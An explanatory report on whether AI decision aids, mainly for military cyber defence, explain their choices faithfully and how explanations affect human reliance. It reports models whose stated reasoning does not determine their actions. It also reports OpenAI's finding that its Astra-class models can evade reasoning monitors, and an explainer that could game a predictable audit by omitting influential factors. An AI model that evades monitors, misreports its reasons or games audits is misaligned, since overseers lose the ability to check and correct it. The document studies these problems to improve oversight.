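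Cheah and colleagues turned the planted-cue test into a reward for two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one of their examples, they ask the model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers "to be helpful". When they insert the word "secretly", the answer becomes "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word if it changed the answer, as it did here, and leave it out if it didn't.

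The reward for each explanation is

r = 1 if (the insertion changed the decision) = (the explanation mentions it), and 0 otherwise

Half of the examples contain insertions that changed the decision, so mentioning every insertion, or none, earns only half the available reward. For evaluation, the team used the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose an insertion changes the decision in 50 of 100 cases. If the explanations mention it in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is

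(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6

Before training, the correlations were near zero. After training with randomly inserted words, they reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the errors were evenly divided between the two kinds, 0.536 would mean that about 77% of the explanations were right about whether the word mattered.

For hints about what the user or a teacher believed, the team reports 0.664 and 0.607. It reports the same pair for another experiment, in which the models learned only to predict whether a hint had changed their decision. This is an odd coincidence and at least one pair may be a mistake, so the result for random words is safer to rely on.

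The models that learned only to detect an influence still failed to mention it in their explanations, and often wrote that the inserted word had no effect. Disclosure also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama's correlation on hints was only 0.178, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A developer who trains an explainer to report the influence of labels therefore cannot assume that it will also report the influence of a schedule.

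Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions before training began and did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels, rather than from better disclosure.

This problem would disappear if a separate language model learned to explain a finished policy, since training the explainer would not change the policy. A developer could alter one factor in an alert, run the policy again, and reward the explainer for mentioning that factor only if the policy's choice changed. This would be better than the reward Yang and colleagues used, which can be high simply because an explanation makes the action easy to guess. The method is still only a proposal, and the explainer would learn to describe the policy's behaviour from its inputs and outputs, not from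 its internal workings.

In the experiment by Cheah and colleagues, the model receives its decision and then writes the explanation. The training therefore aims at accurate reporting and does not ensure that reasoning written before an action would determine that action.

*Why2Speak* examines a language model that decides when to intervene. Training raised the agreement between the model's stated reason and the correct category from 0.378 to 0.474. The study also used *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations. The probes' readings matched the stated reasons after the model had written its reasoning, but the probes could have been picking up the text itself. The match largely disappeared when the probes were applied before the reasoning began. This does not prove the stated reasons were false, because the model could have worked them out as it wrote,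 but it gives little support to the idea that the model was reporting a reason it already held.

### Driving models that reason before they act

Foutter and colleagues used 200 driving scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo, an existing driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning had not changed or had become worse. Better actions are therefore not good evidence of better reasoning, as the invented GRPO example suggested.

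The team then trained its own planner with an extra reward for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. The reward came from a smaller model, Pinocchio, trained on about five judgments per example by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a test sample, depending on the check. The next table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenarios in Germany. A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks described in the previous section.

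| Training | Average path error | Consistent traces |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for an accurate path and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The consistency reward helped but slightly reduced accuracy, and almost four in ten traces still failed a check. Gemini also graded these final results, so part of the improvement may come from the planner learning to produce traces that Gemini passes.

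In a harder test, the team edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. To pass, a model had to recognise the hazard in its reasoning and change its path accordingly. The new planner did this in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6%. That is about five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. More importantly, both planners failed in over 90% of scenes. In one scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then sped up.

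An operator who reads "slow down" before the car moves would reasonably expect it to slow down. Text that appears before the action gives the operator a chance to intervene, but these results show that someone still has to check that the action follows from the text.

Explanations from newer models may be harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, could evade monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored. Reasoning that is harder to monitor is not necessarily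 false in ordinary use, but a staff that had checked one model's reasoning could not rely on that result after an upgrade.

### An audit in four layers

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) propose a more complete audit in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, which is about education and doesn't use reinforcement learning. They first fit a statistical model that estimates how much taking advanced mathematics courses raises a student's chance of going to a four-year college. They then train a small language model to reproduce the estimate, recommend for or against the courses, and explain why.

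Each explanation has to follow a ledger that breaks the estimate into parts. For one student, the estimate of 0.2150 is the sum of a baseline of 0.2289, five cited contributions totalling −0.0340, and a residual of 0.0201 for whatever the other terms do not capture. The audit compares the explanation with this ledger and then checks the decision.

| Layer | What the audit checks in the education study | A version for the operational server |
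|---|---|---|
| Ledger | The terms add up, and every number in the text comes from the ledger | The text gives the right size and sign for each attribution |
| Factors | The text cites the factors that influenced the estimate | Changing the cited factors changes the policy's output |
| Decision | The recommendation matches the correct one, or the original model's if nobody knows the truth | The text supports the action that the policy chose |
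| Worst error | How often the text recommends courses to students they would harm | How often the text supports Remove when an intruder has root access |

On real data from 1,834 students, 98.8% of the explanations passed all the ledger checks. But the small model recommended the courses to every student, including the 34 for whom the original model had advised against them. Its decisions still matched the original model's 98.1% of the time, which is the rate any model would get by recommending the courses to everyone regardless of their data.

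Pan and colleagues also ran a simulation where they knew the true effect for every student. In the most lopsided version, about 97% of students benefited from the courses. With a realistic statistical model as its teacher, the language model wrote explanations that passed the ledger checks 99.8% of the time, but it recommended the courses to every student they would harm. Most of these errors came from the statistical model, which had made the same mistake for 92.6% of those students. About a quarter of the factors cited in the explanations had no influence on the true effect.

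When the language model instead learned from the true effects, it never cited an irrelevant factor. It still recommended the courses to 28.9% of the students they would harm, because it had learned from few examples of such students.

The separation of the layers would carry over well to defence, because an explanation could report an attribution perfectly even when the policy was about to make a disastrous choice. The layer for the worst errors would be easier to apply in a simulator, where a developer can generate as many intrusions with root access as the test needs rather than relying on 34 cases.

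The ledger might not work for explaining a policy's choices. It adds up separate factors and at most one interaction between two of them, and in the real data these terms left 25.7% of the variation unexplained. A policy's choice could depend on combinations of many inputs and on what happened several steps earlier. Reporting a residual would still be useful, because it would show the operator how much of the choice the listed factors fail to explain.

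The factors layer needs the most adaptation. In the simulation, the experimenters knew which factors mattered because they had written the equations. With real data, they could only compare the text with the original model's attributions. For a reinforcement-learning policy, a developer can better test which factors matter by changing them and rerunning the policy.

### Changing a factor and running the policy again

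Suppose the policy gives Restore a probability of 0.6, and the explanation reads "The policy restored the operational server because the alert showed signs of root access." The explanation does not mention the label OP-SERVER. A developer can test it in four steps.

1. Load the same version of the policy and the saved observation, run the policy without changes, and confirm that it still prefers Restore.
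2. Delete the signs of root access, leave everything else as it was, and run the policy.
3. Return to the original observation, change only the label to PLANT-07, and run the policy.
4. Compare the preferred actions.

| Without signs of root access | With the new label | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Another action | Restore | The explanation passes. The compromise policy would give this result. |
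| Another action | Another action | Root access mattered, but the explanation is incomplete. A policy that requires both root access and the label would give this result. |
| Restore | Another action | The explanation is false of this choice. The label policy would give this result. |
| Restore | Restore | Neither factor was necessary on its own. The policy may follow a schedule, or it may restore the server if either factor is present. |

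In the last case, the developer should change both factors together. If the policy then chooses another action, either factor alone was enough for it to choose Restore. If it still chooses Restore, the developer has to test other factors, perhaps the time since the last restore.

The table uses only the preferred action, which can hide a weaker influence. Deleting the signs of root access might lower the probability of Restore from 0.6 to 0.45 and raise that of Remove from 0.3 to 0.4. Restore would still be preferred, even though the signs had affected the policy. Developers should report the probabilities too, and decide before the test how large a change counts as an influence.

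The altered alerts also have to be realistic. If one sensor stops reporting root access while another continues to report it, the policy may react to the contradiction, which never occurred in training. Copying the relevant values from real alerts without root access would be safer. Mayne and colleagues take pairs of real cases from their datasets for a similar reason. If the policy also uses earlier observations, the developer has to change those as well.

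Testing one omitted factor is not enough for a serious audit. If a policy has 30 inputs and the explanation names one, a developer who tests five of the other 29 at random has about a 17% chance of including any particular hidden factor. If that factor influences 20 decisions and the developer makes a fresh random draw of five for each, the chance of testing it at least once rises to about 98%.

The random choice matters because an explainer could learn to exploit a more predictable audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* considers an auditor who can make only a limited number of checks. If the checks depend on which factors the explanation reports, a model can gain by leaving out an influential one. Reserving a small share of the checks to be made regardless of the explanation removes this incentive. Experiments with five language models on four benchmarks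 were consistent with this prediction, although the models responded reliably only when the prompt stated the rule explicitly.

Software such as Elashkin and Grumberg's STACHE can automate some of the search. It finds the smallest changes that alter an action and maps a *robustness region*, the connected set of nearby states in which the action stays the same. For the label policy, this region should include states without signs of root access, which would cast doubt on the explanation. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have so far applied such counterfactual methods only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. A real network has far more states to search.

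A similar test works for reasoning that a model writes before it recommends an action. The developer keeps the alert as it is, replaces "the alert shows root access" with "the alert shows no root access" in the model's reasoning, and lets the model continue from there. If it still recommends Restore, that statement was not necessary for the decision. A language model may answer differently each time, so the developer needs to run each version of the text many times and compare how often the model recommends Restore.

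Passing the test on a single alert is weak evidence that an explainer is faithful. An explainer that always writes "root access" would pass every time with the compromise policy and fail with the label policy. Developers should therefore test an explainer on several policies that choose the same action for different reasons, and check whether its explanations change with the policy.

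## What explanations do to human trust and reliance

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions about when to follow the policy. Militaries usually discuss this in terms of "trust", which can mean how people feel about a system or what they do with it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes *trust*, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. It makes reliance more likely, but workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also affect reliance. An analyst with three other alerts waiting may accept the policy's Restore recommendation despite distrusting the policy, while another who trusts it may never consult it because opening the tool takes too long.

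Relying too much or too little on automation can cause disasters. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the ship's automated navigation malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how failures in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Units' habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the USS Vincennes as a case of too little reliance. By its account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot the aircraft down.

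*Automation bias* is over-reliance on automation, and *algorithm aversion* is the rejection of good automated advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. They add that trust should change noticeably when the system's capability changes, and that it should be specific to particular functions. An explanation that raises an analyst's general trust in the policy may not help with a particular alert. An explanation would be more useful if it raised trust in the policy's sound recommendations and lowered it in unsound ones.

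### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. A person makes an error by rejecting a right recommendation or accepting a wrong one. The acceptance figures below are invented to show the difference between persuading people and helping them judge.

| Explanation | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
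| None | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| Merely persuasive | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 76 + 2 = 78 |
| Exposes errors | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 76 + 14 = 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises the score by two points, and a developer could honestly report that users decided better with it. But a user who accepted every recommendation without reading would score 80. The score rises because the explanation pushes users to agree with a system that is usually right, while they lose nearly all their ability to spot its mistakes.

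The value of the two-point gain depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The persuasive explanation leads the user to accept 22 recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, of which 12 are right and 10 are wrong. It makes outcomes worse overall if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In the simplified server example, a mistaken Remove does almost 12 times as much harm as an unnecessary Restore. An explanation that persuades analysts to accept Remove can therefore do a lot of harm.

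The gain also depends on the policy staying as accurate as it was. Suppose the network changes, as it did when the technician renamed the server, and only half of the recommendations are now right. If users still accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, they decide correctly 70% of the time with no explanation, 52.5% with the persuasive explanation and 82.5% with the one that exposes errors.

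### The case for explanations

An analyst who receives only the recommendation "Restore the operational server" can either trust it or work through the problem from scratch. If the recommendation comes with a reason, such as that the alert shows root access, the analyst can check the alert for that one detail, which might take seconds. The best argument for explanations is that they could help analysts make decisions both faster and better.

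An explanation can also reveal a fault that affects many decisions. An analyst who learns that the policy restores whichever machine is labelled OP-SERVER knows to distrust its decisions about any machine with a new name. LangXRL's explanations helped developers find more of an agent's faults. Novices may also learn rules from explanations, such as that Remove fails against root access, and be able to apply them when the system is down.

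Too little trust is also a problem, because a commander who won't use a tool without being given reasons gets no benefit from its accuracy. In the table's first row, the user rejects 16 right recommendations and accepts 8 wrong ones, so unwarranted doubt causes twice as many errors as unwarranted acceptance.

The argument assumes that explanations for wrong recommendations look different from explanations for right ones. A language model that is given only the alert and the word "Restore" will write about as good a case for an unnecessary restore as for a necessary one. Reading the explanation cannot help the analyst tell the two cases apart, though checking its factual claims might. The argument also assumes that the analyst has time to check those claims, and that the ones that pass are relevant to whether the action is right.

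User studies of reinforcement-learning agents that come with explanations support only part of this argument. LangXRL also improved people's results when they worked with an agent, but a joint score does not show how much of the gain came from accepting good advice and how much from refusing bad advice. The 29 participants who read decision-path explanations had to predict an agent's next move but did not have to decide whether to follow it.

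### An assistant that took attention away

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested a working assistant in a simulator. The team came from CAE, a simulation and training company, and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Participants protected a sensitive site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They sent these units to investigate and then resolve threats such as intruders and false alarms.

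The assistant consisted of three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, based on the mission and US Army training manuals. A second, faster model read the simulator's event log and proposed the next step within about ten seconds. The third answered the participant's typed questions and explained the reasoning behind a suggestion when asked.

Ten CAE employees with no military experience took part. Each played four sessions, with and without the assistant, at low demand (five threats, one after another, in ten minutes) and high demand (14 threats, some at the same time). The team varied the order of the sessions to balance out learning effects.

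| Average result | Low demand, alone | Low demand, assisted | High demand, alone | High demand, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds before investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Perceived workload (out of 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

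The assistant did not improve any of these results. At high demand, participants investigated significantly fewer threats with it, about nine of the 14 instead of nearly 12. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was "comparable across conditions", which is a little generous given that drop. The differences in threats resolved and speed were not significant, nor was the rise in overall workload, although participants felt more pressed for time.

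Eye tracking suggests why. Participants spent very roughly a fifth of each session looking at the assistant instead of the site. They rarely asked it for more information, typing on average about one question of their own per session, plus four yes-or-no replies to its offers. If a design puts explanations behind a "why?" button, busy operators probably won't press it.

Ratings of trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 at low demand to 52.5 at high demand. The models and prompts were the same in both conditions, so the drop may reflect frustration with a wordy display rather than a judgement about the advice. The advice may also have got worse when several threats overlapped, since the assistant did not know where the units were. The team did not measure the accuracy of the advice, so the cause is unclear.

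For the same reason, it doesn't report how many right and wrong recommendations people accepted. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. They read the logs and judged most suggestions credible, but found several hallucinations. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water. When someone asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although there was only one.

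A study of ten novices doing a simple task is weak grounds for any general conclusion about decision aids. The right response to nearly every threat was to send a suitable unit and not reassign it, so an adviser could add little. Price and colleagues also blame the unpolished interface, and today's models are better and faster. But a better model would not make people read faster, and the study is fair evidence that text burdens the reader even when its content is mostly sound.

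### Following wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn deliberately included wrong advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using a guide to three features, such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each.

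In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation without an explanation and could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was correct. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The probability of changing after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little.

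However, a change of answer is not always a mistake, because these rates combine people who followed wrong advice with people who used correct advice to fix a wrong answer. The top of the curve also depends on very few people, at least for the knowledge part of the index, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

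| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, when the AI advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The gap between the groups is statistically significant, though the range for the cadets is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%. This is decent evidence that future officers are less prone to this error than civilians of the same age.

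The public and the cadets had nearly the same average trust in AI, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often, and a person's trust score did not significantly predict this error. The groups did differ in more specific beliefs. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended to disagree. A questionnaire that asks airmen or soldiers whether they trust AI could therefore fail to show how likely they are to follow wrong advice.

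"Bias" may be too harsh a word for the public's behaviour. They scored 52% in practice on a choice between two answers, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser, and the participants could not know that the advice was wrong about half the time. The cadets had more reason to keep their own answers. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

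Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure looks unreliable. They state that they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count a rejection whenever the participant did not change that answer. But the published numbers of trials, 516 and 1,592, are almost exactly what one would expect if they had kept all easy rounds with AI advice. The rejections therefore probably include many trials in which the participant was right from the start and the advice agreed.

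The description of the adviser is informative about explanations because it was a short text unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the text described extensive testing and 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated behaviour, and it was sensible given what the cadets had been told. It also shows that a short description can nearly double how often people follow a system whose advice is no better. Civilians of the same age hardly responded to the wording (11.7% and 11.4%).

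### What the experiments leave out

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice planted | Explanations shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 10 company employees without military experience | No | On request |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 members of the public | Yes | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Yes | No |
| Decision-path study | 29 people, mostly students | No advice to accept or reject | Yes |

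None of these experiments gave military participants explanations for advice that was sometimes wrong, so they cannot show whether a language model's rationale would bring an operator's results closer to the second or the third row of the 100-recommendation table.

Some indirect evidence points towards the second. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on ways to reduce automation bias. The most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent sentence about root access may be too simple, and a list of 30 feature attributions would be too demanding for most analysts to follow during an attack.

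Participants in the decision-path study often liked inaccurate explanations as much as accurate ones, which suggests the same danger. But neither finding shows how often officers accept a bad recommendation because of the explanation that comes with it.

### Airmen's trust in September 2026

In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) wrote on 20 September that the US Air Force's future plans depend on whether airmen trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. A programme could make them more comfortable without improving their judgement of when an agent is wrong.

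A week earlier, a panel on defence against drones at the Air and Space Cyber Conference discussed trust when an airman has only seconds to respond. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus. He wanted airmen to know that a directed-energy weapon would stop a drone cheaply and save scarce interceptors, so they would be willing to "push that button". He expects people to start inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt is an industry executive with an interest in adoption, not an Air Force leader, but he has a point about the basis for trust. Nobody with seconds to act will read a rationale, so confidence has to come from earlier tests of how the weapon performs.

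MeriTalk reports that Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, wants to build trust through leadership, culture and risk management rather than technical transparency alone, because modern systems are becoming harder to explain. Major General Luke Cropsey, who then ran the service's battle-management programmes, preferred to start with narrow uses. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators in such cases still have a fairly good idea of what the result should look like and can check the AI's work.

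Cropsey's proposal is easier to test because it specifies a condition under which people could catch errors. But it restricts AI to problems that staff already understand, and a planning aid may be most attractive for unfamiliar problems.

### Remedies and their cost in time

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving Tesla's autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedure. The evidence for the remedies below is uneven, and most use some of the time that the system was supposed to save.

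An operator who sees Restore, Remove and Analyse side by side can compare them, and Romeo and Conti's finding about critical engagement gives some indirect support for showing alternatives. However, none of the experiments above compared showing one option with showing several. Alternatives also take longer to read. In the CAE study, participants looked at the assistant for about 22 seconds per threat at low demand and under seven at high demand. Three options with 20 words of reasons each would take perhaps 15 seconds to read, which is negligible for staff planning the next day's operation but too slow for the busier sessions in the simulator.

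A statement of uncertainty takes almost no time to read and can help people decide where to spend their effort. In an invented example, a system marks 60 of its 100 recommendations as high confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 as low confidence, of which 23 are right. An operator who accepts the 60 and checks the other 40 without error makes 97 correct decisions. At two minutes per check, this takes 80 minutes instead of the 200 needed to check everything.

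The labels have to be accurate, though, so developers would have to base them on how often each kind of recommendation succeeds in the simulator, not on the policy's own probabilities. They would have to repeat the measurements when conditions change. The aircraft experiments suggest that cadets would respond to such a label, since they responded to the sentence about testing. They would presumably respond to a false label too, and the young civilians might ignore the label.

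Asking users to choose before they see the AI's advice may help them notice when they disagree with it. For example, an analyst who has already written down "Remove" may be more likely to notice a disagreement than one who starts from the AI's answer. This is plausible, but the aircraft experiments did not test it, because every participant chose first. Even after choosing first, members of the public changed to a wrong answer in about 18% of the easy rounds with wrong AI advice, so the method does not fully prevent overreliance. Choosing first might also make people stick to their own mistakes.

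Of these remedies, it adds the most work at the moment of decision, because the person has to do what the system was meant to do for them. For the DASH planners, who needed around 19 minutes to draft courses of action, it would remove nearly all the gain in speed. A unit could require it for one recommendation in ten, chosen at random, which would add about two minutes per recommendation on average. The operator should also enter their choice where the language model cannot read it. The CAE assistant invented extra armed units when a participant asked for them, and a model that agrees so readily might endorse whatever the operator had picked.

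Training on failures is the most practical remedy for people who have seconds to decide, because most of the work is done before the operation. The cadets' results are encouraging, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that they suggest training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, although the cadets' own training is probably not representative of the military today. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public, were better at the task and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Any of these factors could explain some of the difference in results.

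The content of the training probably matters too. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction to AI might make people follow it more, although the curve compares different people and does not track anyone through a course. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A simulator course in which the policy is nearly always right might therefore teach operators to stop checking. For the server, trainees could watch the label policy succeed many times, then encounter the renamed machine and have to work out why Remove has failed.

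Training individuals will not help much if the organisation rewards them for accepting recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust algorithms more than their accuracy warrants. In that case, an officer who accepts a bad recommendation is following orders, and the fault lies with those higher in the organisation. RUSI, a defence think tank in London, considers organisation-wide trust the hardest part of using AI in command and arguably the most important.

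Exercise organisers can at least measure whether any of this works by planting wrong recommendations and recording who accepts them, but they would need to plant many. If an operator accepts six of 20, as in the table's last row, the true acceptance rate could be between about 12% and 54%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take more than 300 wrong recommendations, which is feasible for a unit over several exercises but hardly for one person.
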